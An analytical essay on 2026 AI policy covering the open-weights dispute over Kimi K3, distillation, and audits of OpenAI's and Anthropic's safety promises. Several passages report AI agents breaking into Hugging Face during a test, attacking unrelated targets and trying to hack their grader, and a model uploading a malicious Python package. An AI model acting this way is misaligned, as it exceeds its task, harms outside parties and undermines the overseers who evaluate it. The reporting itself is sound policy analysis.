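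Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research that would make models more capable, and it has kept Claude's weights closed. Keeping them closed is consistent with that statement, and it also protects the product Anthropic sells. Anthropic has been open where openness helps sell Claude. In November 2024, for example, it published the Model Context Protocol, a free standard for connecting AI models to other software, which makes Claude more useful to businesses.

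Zuckerberg made the fullest early case for open models in his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that developers want models they can modify and that nobody can take away, and that a model would be safer if many people inspected it. He said Meta could afford to release its models openly because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta earns its money from advertising and uses models in its apps, so it gains if outsiders improve them. A year later, in his open letter on superintelligence, he wrote that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. However, Meta was also spending far more on its models by then and had more to lose by giving them away.

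OpenAI, by contrast, moved toward releasing weights. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success, Altman wrote in a Reddit comment, preserved by Willison, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weights language model since GPT-2, in two sizes. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, observed that OpenAI kept its most valuable intellectual property to itself. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, with closed weights.

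OpenAI took the danger of misuse seriously before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers trained the model to be as good as possible at biological threats and hacking, as an attacker with the weights might. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This is a better test than asking the original model to misbehave, because anyone who downloads the weights can train away its refusals. But OpenAI designed the test, judged the result and decided to release the model.

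Nvidia's record fits its interest closely. In March 2026 it had the largest organisation on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and users had downloaded its Nemotron models more than 45 million times, according to Briski in *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. It was also working with the French developer Mistral on a new open model. Yet most of CUDA, the programming software that ties developers to Nvidia's chips, is proprietary. Huang told an audience that month that the future was "proprietary and open", which fairly describes Nvidia.

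### Kimi K3 and the open letter

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Willison (2026) reported that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and fills 1.56 terabytes. Holding it in memory takes about a dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips, so it is expensive to run even though the weights are free. The licence requires large companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot called K3 "open-source" in a press release quoted by Fortune (2026), but "open weight" is the accurate term given these licence terms.

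Investors sold shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers, fearing that cheaper and more efficient models would reduce the need for data centres. Huang replied in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that the market had misunderstood: "Free AI should be great for chips." Both had a point, because the investors were worried about efficiency and Huang was talking about price. In the example above, a model that is both free and twice as efficient attracts 85 businesses, which spend $1.275 million on computing. This is still more than businesses spent with the paid model, but the result depends on how many new customers a lower price attracts. Nvidia's sales since then support Huang's claim, with revenue in the quarter to October double that of a year earlier.

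US officials were more alarmed by where the model came from. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions if developers had stolen from American companies. Huang said American firms should "absolutely" be free to use the models. He said a downloaded model doesn't give Beijing a back door, because a company can run it in a sealed-off system and control what it can access. He also thought Anthropic should offer Mythos to everyone.

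On 24 July Huang used his first post on X to share Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 25 signers, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. The letter argues that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models, keep a few firms from dominating, and save customers from being locked into one supplier. It asks the government to pay for shared data and evaluation tools, widen access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions". It admits that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace modified versions, but considers a ban the wrong response.

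The signers never mentioned Kimi K3 or China. That was probably deliberate, since a defence of Chinese models would have been awkward in a letter about American leadership. A week earlier, Xi Jinping had presented China as the champion of openness at a conference in Shanghai (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

More than 270 organisations had signed the letter by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). This slightly overstates the breadth of support, because the total counts Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub separately, as it does IBM and Red Hat. Microsoft organised the letter, which opposes premature restrictions, three years after proposing licences. The two positions are compatible if only the most dangerous models need a licence, but the signers didn't say whether any models should need one.

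### Distillation and Amodei's reply

To distil a strong model, a developer might send it millions of questions, record its answers and reasoning, and train another model to imitate them. This takes much less computing than learning everything from raw data. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling an American model.

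Amodei responded on 27 July, after critics had asked why Anthropic hadn't signed. In his statement for Anthropic, he called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed a ban on Chinese ones. He reasoned that barring American businesses from using them would not stop terrorists or the Chinese army from doing so. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against "industrial-scale" distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

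The two sides partly agree on distillation. The signers defended it as a normal technique but wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, and Amodei said he wanted the same. Huang also accepted penalties for breaking contracts. The two sides disagree about how much harm the copying does. Amodei thinks it lets China come within a few months of the American frontier despite having fewer chips, while Huang told Axios that learning from other sources of knowledge, including AI, is "fundamental to intelligence".

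David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture the year before, was among those who suspected it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei admitted that a ban would shield companies like his from competition, and his rejection of it counts in his favour. But fewer chips and less distillation would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic can easily afford safety tests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) found Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies.

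### OpenAI in the middle

OpenAI and Google didn't sign the letter at first, but both added their names that weekend. TechRadar's headline was *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The day before the letter appeared, Greg Brockman had avoided criticising a ban directly but told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". The letter defended distillation in general, but OpenAI objected to one use of it, having accused Chinese developers of copying its models.

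Axios reported that Altman talked with the White House that same week about tools that would let the government slow AI development in an emergency. He wanted the government, not any one company, to hold those tools and decide when to use them. Such tools are partly compatible with open weights. A government could stop a new open frontier model from being trained, because training one takes huge data centres that it can find and inspect. But it could not stop people from running and modifying weights they already had.

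### How well the economic prediction holds

| Company | Weights or tools released | Kept back | Effect of others' free models | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron models | Most of CUDA | More demand for chips | Signed at once; Huang promoted the letter |
| Microsoft | Small models called Phi | Copilot | More cloud customers, but a threat to its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Organised the letter |
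| Meta | Llama models | Advertising systems | Cheaper models for its apps | Signed at once |
| OpenAI | Whisper, gpt-oss | Its strongest models | Cheaper competition | Signed late |
| Anthropic | Model Context Protocol | Claude's weights | Cheaper competition | Declined; opposed a ban and asked for testing |

The prediction works best for Nvidia, so Huang's support for open models is weak evidence of his principles. He would support them whether or not he believed they made the world safer. His warning about a "single source of failure" would be more convincing if he applied it to AI chips, for which nearly everyone depends on Nvidia. The letter welcomes competition in chips, but Nvidia could do much more to help competitors by opening CUDA.

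Microsoft supported open models more strongly than its mixed interests would suggest, perhaps because its cloud business matters more to it than its shareholdings. Amazon and Google, which have also invested in Anthropic and run large clouds, both signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell nearly the same thing but made different choices, so their business model can't be the whole explanation. Forlini (2026) suggested in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI feared letting the government decide which models companies may offer. That is plausible, but Anthropic had even more reason to fear this, because the government had forced its models off the market in June. Anthropic still asked for mandatory testing. Either Amodei believes what he says about the danger, or he thinks clear rules would be better for Anthropic than unpredictable orders, or both.

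### The safety arguments

Either side could be right, whatever its interests. The best case for open weights starts from the fact that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever American companies do. Attackers can use foreign models, steal closed ones or trick them into helping. A hospital or small software firm without special access to a model like Mythos then has to defend itself with publicly available models, and it is safer if those are good. Outsiders can also study an open model without the developer's permission, which matters because closed models fail too. In July, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and other executives had to press it for details. Finally, nobody can switch off an open model for all its users, the way Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were switched off for their customers in June.

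The best argument for caution is that a release can't be undone. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add safeguards, watch for abuse or withdraw it. None of this works for weights people have already downloaded, and NIST (2026) confirms that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. The comparison with open-source software is also weaker than the signers suggested. Programmers can read code line by line and send everyone a fix, but they can't read trillions of parameters that way, and an attacker has no reason to install a safer version.

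Amodei added that attack and defence may be unequal in some fields. A company can patch software within hours of finding a flaw. He feared that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even in the best case. Broad access could therefore help defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology, so it is hard to justify any general claim that openness is safe or dangerous.

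The best evidence on Kimi K3 supports both sides. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked the model to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. This suggests that defenders with the best closed models were still well ahead.

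But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, whereas the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do. An ordinary criminal can't switch those off, so the closed models' lead over Kimi K3 is smaller for him than the scores suggest, and Kimi K3 may even be more useful. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The testers capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. At Moonshot's prices, that would cost at most $1,500 per attempt, or $15,000 for all ten. The same attack takes a human expert about 20 hours. No one was defending the simulated network, so a real attack would be harder.

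Amodei wants tests like these to settle the argument, which seems better than deciding in advance. His proposal formally treats open and closed models alike, but it would affect them differently. The developer of a closed model that failed could add better monitoring and try again, while an open model would have to be safe even after strangers retrained it. He pointed to research on new training methods that might make this possible. He also accepted that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. Otherwise American developers would wait for approval while Chinese ones published their weights.

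### What has happened since July

The White House sided mostly with the signers. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that on 4 August the White House showed companies a framework for voluntary testing that exempts open-weights models made by American companies, and that it had no plans to publish the document. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities are supposed to be tested, though open ones may be added if they become much more capable. Kimi K3, which started the dispute, also falls outside the framework.

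Amodei kept asking for mandatory tests. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks replied in August that mandatory tests would create "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences) and would handicap the United States because China wouldn't adopt the same rules. A writer for Just Security, a website on security law and policy, called for more testing of Chinese models and direct measures to weaken their developers. The writer cited one government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams.

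*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist. Anthropic had meanwhile acted against distillation by reporting large-scale attempts to copy Claude and by stopping users from editing conversation records, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. If Chinese models now fall behind, Amodei may say that these measures worked. But the new limits on renting chips abroad took effect a month later, so it will be hard to tell which was responsible.

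## Checking the safety promises

Safety promises are hard to check because companies rewrite them and do most of the work where outsiders can't see it. They are simpler to evaluate in one way than limits on chips and distillation, where several causes act at once, because each company was talking about its own models and staff.

### How to audit a promise

A reader should first copy out the original wording with its date, because later accounts tend to present it more favorably, and then compare it with every later version. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by keeping old versions of its safety policy online, several of them with the changes marked. When a company replaces a page without saying so, the Internet Archive often has the earlier text.

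The next step is to weigh the evidence that the company kept its promise. The company's own assurance is the weakest evidence. A document that anyone can read is better, and a finding by someone who had inside access and doesn't depend on the company's goodwill is best.

If the wording changed, the reader should check what reason the company gave and when. An explanation published with the change deserves more trust than one given after somebody noticed it. It also matters whether the company already knew the facts it now cites when it made the promise.

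In the narrow sense, a company breaks a promise when it acts against the wording in force. If it changes the wording first, it hasn't broken the promise, but people who relied on the old version have still lost something. The difference now has legal consequences in California, where SB 53 has required the largest developers since January 2026 to follow the safety frameworks they publish under that law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

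### OpenAI and independent audits

In February 2023 OpenAI recommended independent audits before release and promised to say more that year. It also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

OpenAI kept its promise to say more. In December 2023 it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which explained how it would measure dangerous capabilities. Qualified third parties would audit the results as often as an internal advisory group decided, or when OpenAI's leaders or board asked. This turned a recommendation for the industry into a promise by OpenAI, but dropped the requirement that audits come before release.

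OpenAI loosened the wording in April 2025. The revised framework called for outside evaluation when OpenAI judged that a release needed deeper testing and suitable testers were available. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI publicly announced the change.

OpenAI's record on outside testing is better than these conditions suggest. Outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute early access to new models. But the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days, when they had previously had months. Testers also examine a model with whatever access the developer allows, and they don't check whether the company followed its own procedures, as an auditor would.

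A dispute in February 2026 showed why somebody should check these promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI may have meant that from the start, but it was interpreting its own ambiguous wording in its own favour.

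### The Charter clause on helping a rival

"Planning for AGI and beyond" mentioned the promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, but left out the suggested trigger, which was that the rival was likely to succeed within two years. By late 2026 that trigger no longer seemed remote. Altman expected AGI by the end of the year, Amodei thought comparable systems likely by early 2029, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race. OpenAI is not known to have declared that the clause applied.

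OpenAI can reasonably say that it is as close to AGI as anyone, so no other project is ahead, or that Anthropic is not the kind of project the Charter meant. Since OpenAI decides both questions, no reader can show that it has broken the promise, and OpenAI could probably never be forced to keep it. The clause would mean more if OpenAI said which competitors might qualify and what evidence would persuade it that one was ahead.

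### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made the most precise safety promise of 2023 in July, when it said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Aligning superintelligence means getting AI systems that are far more capable than humans to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, would lead a new team to work on this. OpenAI said the team's work would be in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

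Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to products. *Fortune* then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised fifth of compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

That summer several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company answered that the 20 percent had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team's research. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement. If work on existing products counts, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with filters and tests it would have run anyway.

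The phrase "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing power had roughly tripled each year since 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023, the pledge covered 20. After three years of tripling, it would have 2,700 units, and those 20 would be 0.7 percent of the total. OpenAI could therefore have kept the pledge as worded while devoting a shrinking share of its computing power to the problem.

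OpenAI has never published how much it spent. Judging by Leike's complaint and *Fortune*'s sources, it probably broke the promise as first worded, at least during the team's short existence. The four years end in July 2027, and the company could show whether it kept the promise by publishing a single figure.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the commitments it had promised in March 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model crossed a threshold, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to add stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

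Anthropic also committed to pausing training if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced safety levels and the pause commitment |
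| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Allowed six months between evaluations instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; added safety goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Made clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
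| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its safety policy after the first year and admitted several lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set of tests wasn't designed to show the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that none of this had added much risk. Few companies publish such a list, though Anthropic chose what went into it and responded partly by making the rules more flexible.

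Until May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard did not require Anthropic to protect its model weights against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet in the same month that the company first applied it.

Anthropic weakened another commitment more gradually. In 2023 it said it would define ASL-4 before training models that needed ASL-3, but it dropped that deadline in a later version of its policy. In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, it described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

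### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic gave three reasons for the February 2026 rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time the trials ended.

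Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that found protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

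Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but preferred to admit the problem. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Ambiguous test results are a weak reason for dropping the pause commitment. They made it harder to convince other people, but Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure, so the policy still restrained it. The impossibility of some safeguards is a better reason, but it is weaker than it seems, because the pause commitment existed for exactly the case in which Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough. Anthropic had changed its view of whether pausing alone would do any good. In 2023 it could already have foreseen fast competitors,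 and the footnote on competitors in the policy's early versions suggests that it did.

Anthropic still makes a weaker promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and *TIME* reported that the company has promised to delay development if its own leaders judge both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic has a reasonable record so far on the promises that replaced the old rules. It published its first risk report with the new policy and another in August, within its six-month limit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the method of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. By April Anthropic had also met two of its published safety goals, though one was only to launch a set of ambitious security projects,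 which is much easier than finishing them. Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

### The critics' reply

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. He reports that many now expect the company to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. Anthropic itself credits its first policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If it is right about that influence, competitors may also follow its retreat from the commitment.

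Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, made a longer list of complaints in October, which included the rewrite and Anthropic's heavy spending on computers and on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also objected to the Frontier Compliance Framework, a second document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy laws such as SB 53. He considered it weaker than the main policy because it has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. This matters to an auditor because Anthropic can be fined for breaking a promise in the compliance document but may not be for breaking one in the main policy.

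Amodei answered Calvin at length, which few chief executives would do. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he defended the new policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, and called the spending ordinary business. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled other matters better, such as a letter in which it blamed faulty test settings for incidents of Claude hacking outsiders. He then listed decisions he considered sacrifices, among them the delay of Mythos, strict filters on biology and the clash with the Pentagon. Most were real sacrifices, but they don't answer the complaint about the pause, because Anthropic could have kept other promises and still abandoned that one.

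The harshest criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its safety branding to court investors, staff and the public. The center also published the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023.

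The signers disagree about almost everything else. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) lists safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible among them. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Nate Soares, who had commented on Altman's draft in 2023. In the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the organisers present the statement as a challenge to Anthropic's image ahead of its share sale.

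Some of the charges are more accurate than others. The signers say that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges, but the company announced and explained the February rewrite in a long post. "Quietly" better describes the May 2025 footnote. The charge that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while building it is accurate, and Amodei doesn't deny it. He thinks a careful company has to be at the frontier to influence the others, but that reasoning can be used to justify developing AI at almost any speed.

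The critics have interests too. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised Musk's xAI, which competes with Anthropic. One of xAI's co-founders signed the statement, which names only Anthropic although OpenAI and Google are pursuing the same technology. The organisers respond that only Anthropic sells itself as the safe choice. Holding a company to its own advertising is fair, but the statement doesn't compare the companies' safety, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors.

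### What Microsoft and Nvidia told the White House

Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023. According to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they promised internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. They also promised to protect unreleased weights, share information about risks, let outsiders report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, and report publicly on their systems' abilities and limits. Finally, they promised to study AI's harms to society and to use AI to help solve society's greatest problems.

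Nvidia and seven other companies joined the White House's voluntary AI safety commitments in September 2023. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* notes that companies faced no punishment for breaking them. The commitments about specific models also applied only to systems more powerful than any available in mid-2023. Because Nvidia mostly sells chips, much of the text had little bearing on its main business.

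Several of Microsoft's promises resulted in published documents. The company released the first of its promised annual reports on responsible AI in May 2024, about a year after Smith's blueprint, and a second in June 2025. In February 2025 it issued a framework for judging whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act autonomously in dangerous ways. Nvidia published its own assessment of frontier risks around the same time, and it releases descriptions of its open models that anyone can check against the models.

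Readers can't confirm most of what these papers describe. Microsoft, for example, says that separate teams attack its high-risk systems before release, but only Microsoft knows how often those teams recommended a delay or whether the company followed their advice.

The clearest outside evidence on Microsoft concerns ordinary computer security. After hackers linked to China read US officials' email in 2023, a government review board with access to Microsoft's staff found the company's security culture "inadequate". The review shows how much an investigator with access can find that a company's own report would leave out. The breach didn't involve AI models, so it doesn't prove that Microsoft failed to protect their weights. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

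### Scoring companies from public documents

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most thorough check on the 2023 promises. It scores 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was just over 50 percent. Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took the next five places after OpenAI, each scoring at least 60 percent. All of the top six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Nvidia, which ranked below them, is not a member.

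The companies scored lowest on protecting unreleased weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company has good reasons not to describe its defences to thieves, so a zero may not mean weak protection. A score can also be too high, because a company that publishes a description of a bug-reporting scheme can earn the points even if it ignores the reports.

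The scores therefore measure disclosure better than safety. They also depend on the researchers' interpretation, since the commitments often left unclear what a company had to do. The researchers put much of the blame on the White House, which created no way to monitor the promises or tell the public about them. Two years later, the researchers still found it highly uncertain what many companies had done.

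The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more subjects, from risk assessment to how companies treat whistleblowers, and a panel of experts assigns the grades. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies, but not Microsoft or Nvidia. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, the highest grade any company got, and no company did better than a D on plans for controlling superhuman AI. The institute surveys companies and reads their documents, but it can't inspect their models or offices. It also campaigns for strict rules. Its experts graded against a standard that no company had promised to meet, so the index is more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether one of them kept its word.

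### The call for a slowdown

OpenAI described a two-week pause in training and new security controls after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). Two weeks is short, but this was one of the few known times a leading developer stopped training for safety reasons. No published promise had set the length of the pause or the conditions for ending it.

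On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* reports that the post spread widely (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Three days later Amodei published his call to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents might take over computers across the internet. Anthropic had had milder incidents of its own. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions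 one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software.

Amodei also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so researchers would have learned little from them in the extra time. This is close to the defence of racing early that Alexander set out in 2023, and by that reasoning it was now time to slow down.

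Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Only the first step is a promise, because Anthropic committed to it immediately, without waiting for other companies, while the other two are proposals. The promise is fairly firm, since it specifies who will act and when, and the evaluators could report a failure. By November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that work with the evaluators had begun.

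Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei, but their approval of a slowdown doesn't commit them to one. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also asks what the two companies had to gain. A coordinated slowdown would let the leaders keep their positions while spending less on the race, so their support for it is weaker evidence than a company's decision to slow down on its own.

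Huang took the opposite side, complaining that month about "doomsday narratives" and ulterior motives. He has an evident motive of his own, since developers who train fewer models need fewer of Nvidia's chips. He has been consistent, though, in never claiming to fear the technology.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic didn't appear to slow down in the following weeks. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 5 November 2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year.

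Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Gangwar adds that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

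A six-week delay is short. If Anthropic really is working at double last year's pace, it would do as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have done in 92 weeks at the old pace. It would still advance about 77 percent faster than before, even if all progress stopped during the delay, which it won't. But no rule required Anthropic to wait, so critics who expected it to do nothing inconvenient once the pause commitment was gone were too pessimistic.

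It is hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to hurt the business. Amodei couldn't be sure of that reaction beforehand, but he had another reason to make a gesture, because the signers of the MisAnthropic statement had attacked Anthropic only twelve days earlier. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI joined the call for guardrails. The evidence would be stronger if a competitor overtook Anthropic during the six weeks and Anthropic still didn't end the delay early.

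The second essay also contains a promise to stop under certain conditions. Amodei wrote that pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, because he believed that people could build AI safely. He added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This resembles the commitment to pause that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. The new promise has no threshold, test or deadline, and it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

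In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that care and competence can make the risks very small, and thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If Mowshowitz is right, the condition for stopping may already exist and Anthropic would be among the last to recognise it. He agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stronger laws than Congress. Yet the draft bill Anthropic had recently shown Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei had already conceded that the company handled the draft badly.

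### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft did not sign.

The text had no dates. They followed on 3 December, after the administration's AI task force met the companies, a meeting that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also covers. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

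| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little; several signers already had such teams |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms, if the company publishes them |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The document itself |
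| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company or its auditor reports on them |
| 31 January 2027 | Have a committee of independent directors check compliance | Whether it met, but the companies promised only to "aim" for this |

None of these deadlines had arrived by early December. Anthropic has made the most visible start with its embedded evaluators, although it would have to say whether they count as its auditor. The companies will probably meet most of the December deadlines, because hiring a firm and publishing a plan take little time.

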